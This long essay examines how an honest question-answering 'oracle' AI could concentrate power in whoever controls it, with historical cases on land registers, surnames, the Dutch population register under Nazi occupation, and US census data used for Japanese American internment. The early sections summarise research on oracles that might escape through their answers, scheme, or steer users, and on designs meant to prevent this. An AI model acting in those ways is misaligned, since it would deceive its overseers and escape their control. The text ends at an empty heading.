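# Honest oracle AI and the power of those who control it

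## What an honest oracle is and how its answers can give power

In the study of artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. A person reads the answer and decides what to do about it. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle, but writers usually use the word for a system that can answer questions on nearly any subject at least as well as human experts. Some AI researchers think oracles are a safer path to very capable AI than agents, which pursue goals by acting on their own, because a machine without goals would have no reason to deceive people or take power from them.

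Even if an honest oracle is safe, somebody will own it, choose the questions and see the answers first. Those people might be able to use true answers to dominate everyone else. This problem is separate from the machine's safety and older than AI, since whoever holds a census or a land register can use it to answer questions.

### Why researchers proposed oracles

In his early essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that "every now and then" someone proposes a superintelligence that answers questions instead of acting. His objection, quoted at length in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, is that answering hard questions already requires goals. The system has to plan how it gathers knowledge and then pick one answer from an enormous number of possible responses. People overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a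 goal.

The main early paper is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They argued, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) recounts, that isolating an AI as an oracle offers little guarantee if its aims differ from those of its users. The tenth chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range aims. The oracle's main attraction in that comparison is that its makers can box it, cutting every connection to the world except the channel for answers.

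An oracle can still affect the world through that channel, because users act on what they read. As a worst case, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that gets its highest reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer that would lead its keepers to let it out. The paper's "counterfactual oracle" design removes the motive to escape. With some small probability, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a scoring rule that is highest, on average, when o equals the true expected value of F, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it does not. The oracle gains nothing by tricking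 a reader, because it is rewarded only for answers nobody reads. The paper's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of harmless answers, such as yes and no.

Recent proposals try to build an oracle that never acquires a motive to scheme. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns from a fixed body of data and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. (Their full design, Scientist AI, adds a check that can block answers.) To scheme, the predictor would have to distort many answers in ways that fit together, and nothing in its training pushes it to do so. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) objects that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error still has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable, or to nudge users towards easier questions. The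 fixed dataset is meant to address this problem, and the approach seems reasonable in principle, but the proof that dangerous predictors are rare relies on assumptions about training that experiments have not yet confirmed.

All of this work protects people from the oracle. It offers much less protection from the person holding the oracle.

### Honesty, lack of agency and good use

Suppose the engineering succeeds and the system is honest. Whether it has designs on anyone is a separate question, and so is whether it is safe to have around.

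An honest oracle states only what its evidence supports and how uncertain it is. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". When a calibrated system gives events a 70 per cent probability, about 70 per cent of them happen. A non-strategic system does not choose its answers for their effects. An honest oracle can still be wrong, because it may have too little data or computing time. Its answers may also be incomplete, since it responds to the question it is asked, and people other than the asker may never hear them.

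A non-agentic system has no goals of its own and little or no ability to act. This doesn't determine whether its answers are accurate. A land surveyor has goals and can still report a boundary correctly, while a bathroom scale has no goals and can still show a weight two kilos too low.

An oracle's lack of agency is also less stable than it looks, because its users can supply the agency. Bostrom noted that someone could ask an oracle for the easiest way to do something, follow the steps, and get the result a genie would have delivered. Bengio and colleagues grant that, despite their guarantees, someone could build their predictor into an agent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a slower process in which the less a user questions the advice of a system confined to talking, the more the system in effect acts through the user. On that account, a safety check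 at launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm an answer can do will change as the user comes to rely on the system.

Whether an oracle is used well depends on its controller, the person or body that decides who may question it, about what, and who sees the answers. Nothing about the machine itself guarantees good use. Bengio and colleagues put deliberate misuse of an honest predictor outside the scope of their argument, which is reasonable for a paper about training. Bostrom addressed it briefly, and *Superintelligence 15* summarises his point that an oracle might work exactly as its makers intended and still be misused. The chapter itself goes further. It describes an oracle as a source of great power that could give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow world domination, and warns that this power might be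 illegitimate. Accepting questions only from an authorised person would not remove the danger, since that person could turn corrupt or give in to blackmail. For this reason Bostrom declined to rank the oracle as plainly safer than the sovereign, which its makers could at least design to favour nobody in particular.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) generalizes the same worry, arguing that a few humans in control of an obedient AI at or above human level would hold an unparalleled concentration of power. But the paper assumes an AI strong enough to dominate humanity, and this would still need to be shown for a system that only answers questions.

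### What power means here

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to", which is roughly ability, from "power over", a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he otherwise wouldn't. She can affect his interests (by breaking his arm), his options (by threatening to), or his beliefs and desires. In Lazar's example of the last kind, Alice gets Bob to hand over company secrets by showing him evidence, which need not be false, that disclosure would benefit society.

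Lazar measures power over people by its degree, by how much of their lives it covers, and by how few people hold it over how many. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts the work of the sociologist Max Weber and defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even against resistance. Under their definition, power concentration is extreme when AI helps a small group acquire power, the group then uses it to disempower a majority, and the arrangement finally becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Most real abuses fall well short of this. In the ordinary sense, power becomes concentrated when the ability to decide for others shifts towards a few people who are hard to check or remove. This happens in degrees, and it can happen in a single town as well as worldwide.

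### Three routes from a true answer to power

**Finding and predicting people.** Suppose a provincial governor asks an oracle which adults in a town of 40,000 are most likely to help organise a strike next month, and where they sleep. The oracle returns 200 names and addresses, each with a probability of 30 per cent. If the oracle is calibrated, about 60 of those people would have helped and about 140 would not. The governor can have all 200 arrested. The oracle's honesty about its uncertainty doesn't protect the 140, because the governor doesn't mind a 70 per cent error rate and they have no say in the decision. Lazar observes that automated surveillance is faster and cheaper than watching people by hand. An oracle with access to the right records would cut the cost further, because it could identify people without most of the surveillance.

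**Learning methods that others lack.** Suppose a navy asks an oracle how to find submerged submarines from the air, and the oracle gives it a working method for detecting a faint pattern in the surface waves. A rival state that relied on hidden submarines to deter an attack has now lost that protection and may not know it. The answer isn't about any individual, and it is valuable to the navy largely because the rival has not asked the same question. Publishing the method would narrow the gap but might not close it, since a country with no aircraft gains little from learning how to search the sea from one. Stead and Hobbs account for this by distinguishing unequal access to AI from unequal advantage, where everyone can use the system but one party has the security services, factories or market position to profit from it.

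**Controlling what others learn.** Selective release, which means publishing some true answers and withholding others, can mislead people without a single false statement. Suppose a minister asks an oracle how a planned dam will change the risk of flooding in nine districts. The risk falls in seven and rises in two, but the ministry publishes only the seven figures. Residents of the other two districts assume their risk will fall too, and don't object until the dam is built. If the oracle has a long record of being right, they have even less reason to seek a second opinion.

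Withholding a forecast can also affect whether it comes true, because some forecasts change the outcomes they predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if its forecast stayed hidden. If the forecast was made public, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would earn 6 with a hidden forecast would therefore earn 7.8 if a forecast of 6 were made public. The network learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody read its forecasts, so its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

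Honesty does not always determine a single answer, and whoever chooses among the honest answers has some power over the outcome. A public forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come out exactly right (4.2 plus 6.3). The true answer is therefore 6 if the controller keeps the forecast private and 10.5 if the controller publishes it, and the controller chooses which to do. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) deals with the harder case in which several public forecasts would each make themselves true. It proposes reporting the whole set instead of choosing one member, which at least keeps the choice visible.

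In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar treats this third route as a danger in its own right and calls it epistemic interference, meaning that most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. It can also support the other two routes, because people who don't know about the list of strikers cannot object to it.

### Five questions about any oracle

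Much of the governor's power in the strike example came from sources other than the oracle, such as the address records and the police. Five questions help identify these other sources of power, and they apply equally well to a paper register.

1. Who may ask? Any real system has limited capacity, so someone has to choose which users it serves, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* notes. The choice also settles which questions nobody asks. The strikers might have liked to know which officials took bribes.
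2. What records does the answer draw on? Without addresses, even a brilliant system cannot tell the governor where anyone sleeps.
3. Who acts on the answer? The list needs officers, and the submarine method needs aircraft and crews.
4. Who else receives it? People who learn that they are on a list can leave town, and a navy that reads the method can start redesigning its boats.
5. Who can refuse? This might be a clerk who won't enter the query, a judge who won't sign the warrants, or an officer who won't make the arrests (AI could replace some of these people).

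### The case that information coerces nobody

There is a good argument that this worry is misplaced, because an oracle's answers cannot coerce anyone. Coercion takes police, armies and money, and whoever commands them was powerful before the oracle arrived and would remain so without it. Someone with a perfect oracle but none of these would have no way to rule. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, cites the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Hadshar, who takes the danger very seriously, concedes that really good AI does not automatically put anybody in charge of key institutions, and that people who hold power today will fight to keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that one must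 also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail.

This is partly correct, since the governor's list is worth nothing without officers. But the argument assumes that force works equally well whatever its owner knows, and that seems wrong. Suppose 200 of the town's 40,000 adults would help organise the strike, and the jail holds 200 people. Arresting 200 adults at random would catch, on average, one organiser. With the same police force, arresting the 200 on the list would catch about 60. In this example, information multiplies the effect of force, so it is useless when there is no force and can matter a great deal when the force is small and the targets are hard to find. The same reasoning implies that information should add little where force is already overwhelming, or where a ruler is content to punish everyone.

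An invented town proves nothing about real ones, but the two views predict different things. If information adds little, a government that improves its records while its police and budget stay the same should get no better at finding people, taxing them or conscripting them. Burning the records should not save anyone, and a heavily armed state with bad figures should govern about as effectively as one with good figures. If information multiplies force, each of these predictions should fail, most clearly where the targets were well hidden beforehand. There should also be cases where excellent records produced little control because officials refused to use them, which would be evidence that control depends on the people who act as well as on the data. Rulers who paid for registers often paid for more police in the same years, so a correlation between good records and tight control is weak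 evidence. The informative cases are those in which either records or policing changed while the other stayed roughly the same.

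## Land surveys and fixed surnames: how records made people governable

With a complete land register, an official in the capital could look up who owned a distant field and what tax was due on it. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), uses the term "legibility" for how much a state can learn about its people and land from standard records. Most states before the modern period knew little about who their subjects were, where they lived or what they owned.

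### How a survey turned custom into a table

To show the difficulty surveyors faced, Scott describes an imaginary village based on practices he had encountered in Southeast Asia. Families hold cropland only for the main growing season, and every seven years the village redistributes it according to family size and the number of able-bodied adults. After the harvest, anyone may graze animals on it. When a storm fells a tree, the trunk goes to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours, and the leaves and twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off. Everyone in the village understands these rules, but a tax collector who asks who owns a particular field will not get a usable answer.

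Early modern states therefore tended to tax whole communities and let local people divide the bill. This gave local officials a reason to undercount their people, understate their acreage and exaggerate storm damage, and the centre had little means of checking. A cadaster, an official register of land parcels and their owners, solved the problem in roughly these steps:

1. Lawmakers replaced the overlapping customary rights with freehold, so that each parcel had one legal owner.
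2. Surveyors measured every parcel to a common standard. For a Dutch land tax of 1807, they all used the same units and drew their maps at a scale of 1:2,880.
3. Clerks numbered the parcels and entered next to each number the person who owed the tax.
4. Assessors graded the land by soil, water, usual crop and average yield.
5. The tax office worked out a bill from the area and the grade.

The first step changes the village, while the others only describe it. Scott stresses that a land map backed by law creates the system of ownership it appears to record. Under British rule in India, the "permanent settlement" turned the people who paid the land tax into full owners, and millions of cultivators and labourers lost their customary rights to the land. This required no false entries in the register, because the law had made the taxpayers the legal owners.

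People could still ignore the paperwork. When Russian reformers tried to merge peasants' scattered strips of land into single farms, some villagers registered the merger and went on farming their strips as before. During the First World War, czarist officials still did not know how much grain each farmer could spare, so their levies ruined some farmers and left others with hoards.

### Surnames and the local guide

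A land register is of limited use if the tax collector cannot tell which John owes the money. Scott describes a collector in medieval England facing a population in which 90 per cent of the men shared six Christian names. Neighbours told one John from another by his trade, his father or the hill he lived on. An outsider had to ask the neighbours, who might have reasons not to help.

In 1427 Florence attempted a census of its subjects' wealth, land and ages. A third of households in the city gave a second name of some kind, but only a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside did. Many people identified themselves by their father and grandfather, but this often wasn't enough to tell them apart because families reused the same few names. Local elites and ordinary people resisted, the costs grew, and the officials went back to their earlier tax system.

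On 21 November 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered Filipinos to take permanent Spanish surnames from a printed catalogue. Each town received a few pages of the alphabetical list, so in some places everyone's surname began with the same letter. Local officials had to record each person's name, surname, age, marital status, occupation, exemptions, and the tribute and labour owed in a table, and report changes every month. Teachers had to forbid pupils to use any other surname, and priests and officials had to reject any document without the new names. Scott thinks the rule on documents was probably more effective, since few children went to school. A tax list costing 20,000 pesos was forecast to bring in at least 100,000 a year.

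With a fixed surname and an up-to-date register, an official could find the person listed in an entry without a villager to point him out. In practice, though, clerks rarely wrote down people's old names, so the government lost track of who had owned or owed what before the change. An attempted census in 1872 was a fiasco, but by the twentieth century the vast majority of Filipinos bore the new surnames.

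### What local intermediaries lost

Before such records existed, rulers depended on nobles, priests and headmen who knew the district. These people could keep part of the tax, protect their friends and tell the rulers whatever suited them. A register took away their monopoly on local knowledge, and many of them foresaw this. In 1679 the French aristocracy and clergy blocked a national land survey planned by Louis XIV's minister Colbert. Scott observes that surveys generally came earlier where the state was powerful and society was weak, and that conquerors often mapped a colony before their own country.

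A strong state could have caused both the survey and the decline of the intermediaries, so the order of events is weak evidence that one caused the other. Colonial Mexico offers a better test, because a new technology gave the Crown more information about the economy. In the sixteenth century, miners there adopted the patio process, which uses mercury to refine silver. The Crown had a monopoly on selling mercury, so officials could roughly estimate a district's silver output from its mercury purchases. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* (2024) argues that rulers who can't observe a region's output tend to leave it to local elites and accept less revenue and control. It reports that after the new process arrived, the Crown moved to direct rule faster in mining districts than elsewhere, and later invested more there in gathering information. The process may also have made those districts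 more valuable, which would be a separate reason to rule them directly, but the findings are still fairly strong evidence that better information led to direct rule.

It is less clear whether ordinary people lost anything when their local lords did. Equitable Growth's *What can the state see?* describes Anoup, a tenant in sixth-century Egypt, who appealed to his landlord Flavius Apion by recalling that his family had depended on Apion's for generations. The emperor Justinian wanted a countryside of contracts and registered taxpayers. Apion preferred tenants who knew that they were at his mercy and that the emperor was far away, so being illegible to the state does not seem to have made Anoup free.

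This is a fair warning against nostalgia, and Scott gives a similar one. During a severe famine in his invented village, wives who came from elsewhere and have not yet had children get no food and must go home. Records also created new local bosses. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks who understood the French title deeds sometimes became landlords of entire villages. Overall, however, legibility moved decisions from many local people towards one distant centre. That might have been an improvement for a tenant like Anoup, but it would still have concentrated power.

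### Four conditions for disaster

Scott doesn't believe that records ruin anyone by themselves. He argues that the worst state projects of the twentieth century, such as forced collectivisation in the Soviet Union and forced resettlement into villages in Tanzania, required four things together:

- **Administrative ordering of society**, meaning the maps, registers and standard categories that make large interventions possible.
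- **High-modernist ideology**, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific lines.
- **An authoritarian state** that is willing to use its full force to carry out the design.
- **A weak civil society** that cannot resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

Legibility is only the first of these. A government can use the same population register to plan a vaccination campaign or to deport people, as the German occupiers did in Amsterdam.

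The scheme is plausible, but Scott chose his main cases because they were disasters, so we can't tell from them how often the four conditions occurred together without a disaster. He also meant the conditions to explain grand plans that failed. A ruler who only wants taxes, conscripts and quiet doesn't need high modernism, so the second condition seems optional for the narrower purpose of dominating people. An oracle would add a great deal to the first condition. It could also help a ruler bring about the fourth, as the governor's list of likely strikers would.

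### The evidence that legible societies are better governed

If legibility served mainly to oppress people, the most legible countries should be bad places to live, and mostly they aren't. The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017), whose article the study notes Knowt's *Lee, Zhang* summarise, measured legibility by how accurately censuses record ages. People who don't know their age, and census takers who guess, favour certain final digits, especially 0 and 5. In an accurate census each final digit should appear in about 10 per cent of ages, after a correction for the fact that fewer people survive to each higher age. The Myers index measures the departure from this pattern:

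M = ½ × Σ |p(d) − 10|

Here p(d) is the percentage of ages that end in the digit d, and the sum runs over all ten digits. If 20 per cent of ages end in 0, 20 per cent in 5, and 7.5 per cent in each of the other eight digits, M is ½ × (10 + 10 + 20) = 20. M reaches its maximum of 90 when every age ends in the same digit. Lee and Zhang used 90 − M, so that a higher number means a more legible population.

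They collected 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012. M was 0.18 for Canada's 1991 census and 45.67 for Pakistan's 1973 census. To study taxation, they used 399 observations of provinces in 12 countries, controlling for income, distance from the capital, population density and terrain. A one-standard-deviation rise in legibility was associated with a rise in income tax revenue of 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the model, and a rise in tax as a share of provincial output of about 0.06 standard deviations. In a separate comparison of up to 111 countries, more legible countries had lower infant mortality and higher literacy and school enrolment. For Kenya in the 2000s, a one-standard-deviation rise in legibility corresponded to about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

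Lee and Zhang call these results suggestive, not causal, and the Russian census of 1897 gives one reason for caution. Broadstreet's *Count me if you can* calculates an average M of 15.1 for that census, about the level of Mexico in 1960. Russians distrusted the imperial state, which made its data worse. If people hide from governments they fear, decent government will lead to good records as well as result from them.

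D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2015) looked further back in *State First, Then Democracy*, the working-paper version of an article published in 2017. Their index gives a country points for every year between its first state land register and its transition to democracy. A written register earns 0.25 points a year if it covers less than three-quarters of the territory and 0.5 if it covers more; maps earn 0.75 and 1 on the same basis. Sweden began its written register in 1530, started mapping in 1628 and became a democracy in 1914, so its score is 98 × 0.5 + 286 × 1 = 335. According to the paper, however, the early register covered less than three-quarters of the country, so by the index's own rules the score should be about 310. Greece scores 37 and Senegal 0.

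They coded 78 democracies, of which between 26 and 66 had enough data for each regression. With controls for democracy, economic development and, in most models, population, an index one standard deviation higher went with:

| Outcome today | Difference | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness (World Bank scale, about −2.5 to 2.5) | +0.16 | 66 |
| Failed States Index (0 to 120, lower is better) | −5.15 | 66 |
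| Average score in the PISA school tests | +11 points | 42 |
| Infant mortality | about 13 per cent lower | 66 |

Their estimated links to basic administration and to overall quality of government are weaker, statistically significant only at the loose 10 per cent level. In a larger dataset covering 159 countries over a thousand years, D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson (2021) also found that the introduction of cadasters was associated with higher incomes today.

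These findings challenge Scott less than they first appear to. The 2015 sample contains only countries that had been democracies for at least ten years, so it can't show what a good land register does for a dictator who stays in power. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya also agree with Scott about how states acquired their records. They argue that nobody volunteers for a state that can monitor and punish them, so rulers had to override people's wishes, often violently, and democracy restrained the state afterwards. The Swedish registers that supported honest taxation also supported an army that, according to Knowt, took about 1.5 per cent of the population, a larger share than in several major powers.

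An experiment in Liberia separates the effects of information and force more clearly. Okunogbe (2025), in *Becoming Legible to the State*, tested tax notices that named property owners. Payment rose from 2 to over 8 per cent, but only when the notices also stated the penalties. This is what one would expect if information works by making force more effective. The result also fits the French case in *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), which argues that better records may raise revenue only locally when politics is unstable, as it was in the decades of the Napoleonic cadaster.

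*Statistical Capacity and Corrupt Bureaucracies* (2020) argues that where officials are corrupt, collecting more data about firms can leave a country worse off unless protections such as confidentiality improve at the same pace.

### Would accurate answers have prevented the disasters?

One can object that Scott blames knowledge for harm that ignorance caused. The planners in his worst cases knew very little about farming in the places they reorganised, but believed they knew a lot. The czarist grain levies ruined farmers because officials lacked the facts. Scott partly concedes the point when he describes high modernism as a faith that relied on the prestige of science. On this view, the remedy is better knowledge, and an honest oracle would be a very good source because it would state how uncertain it was about a village it had little data on.

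The objection seems right about the failures. With enough data, an oracle would not need a clerk's simplifications. It could keep track of the trunks, branches and twigs, follow the seven-year redistribution, and work out what each family could afford in a bad year. A government could then tax the village without first abolishing its customs. The oracle would still miss some local knowledge, because much of that knowledge exists only in what people do. Scott's example is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by following the written rules exactly.

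Accuracy would also remove a form of protection. France once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, as a stand-in for their size, and peasants responded by building houses with very few openings, which damaged their health for more than a century. If an oracle could estimate each family's wealth directly, peasants would have no reason to build dark houses, but they would also lose a way to pay less tax. An unreported field or a second name that no clerk had written down would likewise stop protecting people. Scott notes that an opaque society escapes some interventions that people want, such as universal vaccination, along with others that they resent, such as income tax. An accurate oracle would make both kinds possible.

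Honest answers would weaken high-modernist ideology more directly than the other three of Scott's four conditions. A planner who asked whether his model villages could feed themselves might learn that they could not, and drop the plan. But a planner who wanted to gather scattered farmers where soldiers could watch them could ask how to do that and get an equally accurate answer. Only the farmers' ability to resist, or some limit on the state's use of force, would then hinder him.

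## Population registers and censuses in the Second World War

Before the Second World War, Dutch officials had built an excellent population register for ordinary administration. It worked like a very narrow oracle, since a clerk could look up almost anyone in the country and give a correct, current address. Under German occupation, the Netherlands lost a larger share of its Jews than any other occupied country in western Europe, and many historians see a connection to the register. If they are right, the case shows how dangerous true answers can become when the controller changes.

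### From administrative cards to deportation lists

Every Dutch municipality had kept a population register since 1850. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how the registers changed from bound volumes to loose cards for each family and then, from 1938, to a card for each person. People had to report every change of address or marital status. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics bureau, promoted the new system as a way to simplify municipal work and help social research. The cards also recorded religion, including membership of a Jewish congregation.

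The occupiers first planned to compile a list of all Jews from these cards, without asking the Jews. Jacob Lentz, who headed the state inspectorate of population registers, advised against it. The cards showed who belonged to a congregation, but the Nazi definition of a Jew depended on grandparents. Although the register was very good, its designers had not planned for that use, and tracing grandparents through older records would take years.

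The Germans therefore made people register themselves. Order 6/1941, issued in January 1941, gave anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent a month to fill in a form for the local mayor. Very few refused, partly because many assumed the authorities could find the information anyway. Lentz's office checked the forms closely and sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted forms. It then counted the results on a rented Hollerith machine, which tabulated data from punched cards. By late August the central register held 160,820 people, of whom the Germans classed about 140,000 as full Jews. Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, recommended the register to every branch of the administration, the police and the courts.

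Lentz also designed an identity card. Nobody in the Netherlands had to carry identity papers before the war, but from April 1941 everyone aged 15 or over needed a card with a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number. The cards of Jews later carried a large "J". Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* describes the special ink, glue and watermarked paper that made the card almost impossible to forge.

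Typists from the Jewish Council, which the Germans had set up to carry out their orders, copied the registration forms for the German office in charge of deportation. Some addresses went out of date, so in 1942 the occupiers ordered municipalities to draw up new lists, most of them due by 15 July. That month trains began to leave the transit camp at Westerbork for the death camps. Most Jews either received a summons at their registered address or were at home when the police came for them.

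The statistics themselves also did harm. In 1941, 18,886 Jews stated that they were married to non-Jews, which later became a ground for exemption from deportation. Lentz's staff thought the figure implausibly high, since people often misread the question. The Germans demanded new declarations, and by the end of November 1942 only about 9,500 people had made one. Tammes thinks thousands more might have qualified for exemption if nobody had counted these marriages.

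### How much the register explains

The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands, and about 102,000 of the country's Jews died. The death rates below come from Seltzer and Anderson, and the police numbers from EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text by a European network for Holocaust research.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
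| Death rate | 73 per cent | 40 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Occupation government | Civilian, dominated by the Nazi Party and the SS | Military | Military in the north and west; the French Vichy government kept wide powers |
| German police | 4,700 | 1,800 | 7,400 |

The historian Johan Blom attributed the Dutch figure largely to an efficient bureaucracy, and above all to near-complete registration and the identity card. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, reports a test of this idea. Croes and Tammes compared wartime municipal lists with a memorial book of the dead, which gave them survival rates for 306 municipalities and 126,619 people. (A misspelt name could turn a victim into a survivor, so their average is about 2.5 percentage points too high.)

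Every municipality registered its Jews in the same way, but survival rates differed widely, so registration alone did not determine who survived. In the province of Drenthe 20 per cent survived, compared with 56 per cent in Zeeland, where officials had started listing Jews in June 1940, before any order required it. In Winterswijk 19 per cent of 260 Jews survived, and in nearby Aalten 59 per cent of 78. Among the larger communities, survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German, though a pro-German mayor made no measurable difference. Survival was higher where more residents were Catholic, and where more Jews had converted to Christianity and could put others in touch with Christian families.

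Near-complete registration was common to all Dutch towns, so it can't explain why survival differed between them, but it could still have lowered survival in all of them. Croes therefore goes too far in concluding that it cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate. Every municipality was also under German occupation, and nobody would infer that the occupation made no difference. The finding about the police even fits the view that information multiplies force, since all the towns had similar lists and more people died where the police were keener to use them.

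A better test of the register's effect would include places that had no register. Tammes compared 21 occupied or allied territories, grouped by whether the authorities registered Jews before deporting or killing them. Death rates were somewhat lower where registration came first, the opposite of what we would expect if it helped the killers, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Latvia, where most registration came after the killing had begun, 95 per cent of Jews died. Across much of eastern Europe, Jews lived close together and local police or neighbours pointed them out to the killing squads.

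So a register was not necessary for genocide. One may have mattered more in the Netherlands, though, because antisemitism was weaker there and a file of addresses could take the place of willing informers. Denmark is the nearest comparison. The authorities there never registered Jews, and more than 90 per cent survived. When the Germans raided the Jewish community's offices for names in September 1943, they found little, because its leaders had moved the files to public archives. But someone also leaked the plan for the round-up, and boats could reach neutral Sweden, so the lack of a register only partly explains the survival rate.

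As further evidence, Seltzer and Anderson say that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, probably because the refugees avoided registration. Croes found no such advantage for German Jews in the country as a whole, although Jews of other foreign nationalities survived more often.

The leading rival explanation, which Griffioen and Zeller give in *The Netherlands*, is that the German police there ran the deportations almost alone and could therefore use deception on a large scale. The police issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and later cancelled them. They left the Jewish labour camps alone until October 1942, then seized the workers and their families, more than 12,000 people, in one operation. In Belgium the police relied on violent raids, and most of the remaining Jews quickly went into hiding. Belgian municipalities had also registered their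 Jewish residents, but police who went to the registered addresses soon found the homes empty.

France is the most informative case because the policing changed while the records stayed in place. In July 1942 French police arrested almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region, using names and addresses from French files. In early September, after protests from the churches and pressure from the United States, the Vichy government suspended large-scale arrests. Thirty trains the Germans had set aside for October went unused. The Vichy leaders acted to protect what remained of their political support, and the deportations later resumed. Still, an accurate card file was of limited use to the Germans while the French police held back.

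On this evidence, control of the police explains more of the gap between the three countries than the register does. The register probably made the first year of Dutch deportations faster and more complete, though nobody has measured by how much. It was less useful for finding people who had left their registered address. The Germans relied on informers and bounty hunters to find them. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis in Amsterdam caught about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. Griffioen and Zeller put the share caught at about a third. In the province of Limburg it was only about 10 per cent, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014).

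### Block maps and a list of names in the United States

The United States had no population register, but it took a census every ten years, and a law kept individual answers confidential. A proposal to open the records to military intelligence failed early in 1940 after the Census Bureau's director, Austin, opposed it. Austin had to retire the next year, and his successor, J. C. Capt, was much more willing to help.

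The 1940 US census had asked for each person's race. Two days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau released the first of several reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for each census tract, a district of a few thousand people. In late February it sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The army moved more than 110,000 people to inland camps.

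None of these tables named anyone. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish "macrodata", meaning totals for large areas such as states, from "mesodata", meaning totals for areas small enough to help people plan operations on the ground. "Microdata" are records of individuals, which are most dangerous when names or addresses are attached. If a city has 2,000 blocks and nine-tenths of a minority live on 80 of them, soldiers with a block map can reach most of that minority by searching 4 per cent of the blocks. Kenneth Prewitt, a later director of the bureau, gave much the same account of the 1942 data in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*.

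Officials can also use a named record to look for a particular person, post a summons, notice who has failed to report, or check whether an identity card is genuine. Capt was willing to let the military check confidential information on individuals even before the law allowed it. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 then permitted the bureau to share census data with other agencies for the conduct of the war, until the provision lapsed in 1947. The bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

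In August 1943 the Secret Service was investigating reported threats against President Roosevelt and asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. The bureau supplied each person's name, address, age, sex, citizenship and occupation, The Honolulu Advertiser reported when the documents came to light.

It took more than sixty years to establish that the US Census Bureau had handed over the names of Japanese Americans during the war. According to Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission on the internment, the bureau had reassured the public since the 1960 census with a story about its refusal to hand over names in 1942. In 2000 it apologised for sharing aggregate data. Seltzer and Anderson suspected that it had shared names too, but the bureau had no record of it. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up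 Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* explains that they eventually found copies of the correspondence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. They published the finding in 2007.

The Washington list came a year after the West Coast removal and from the other side of the country, so there is no sign that the removal depended on names from the census. It probably didn't need them, because the policy applied to everyone of Japanese ancestry in a region, and soldiers and neighbours could usually tell who that was. Most Dutch Jews were harder to identify, so the occupiers needed names, addresses and a stamped "J". They also had a map showing where Jews lived in Amsterdam, but Tammes argues that the map was so deadly because the police had the addresses too. A rule that an oracle must never identify individuals would have prevented the Washington list but allowed the block maps.

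### Refusal and sabotage

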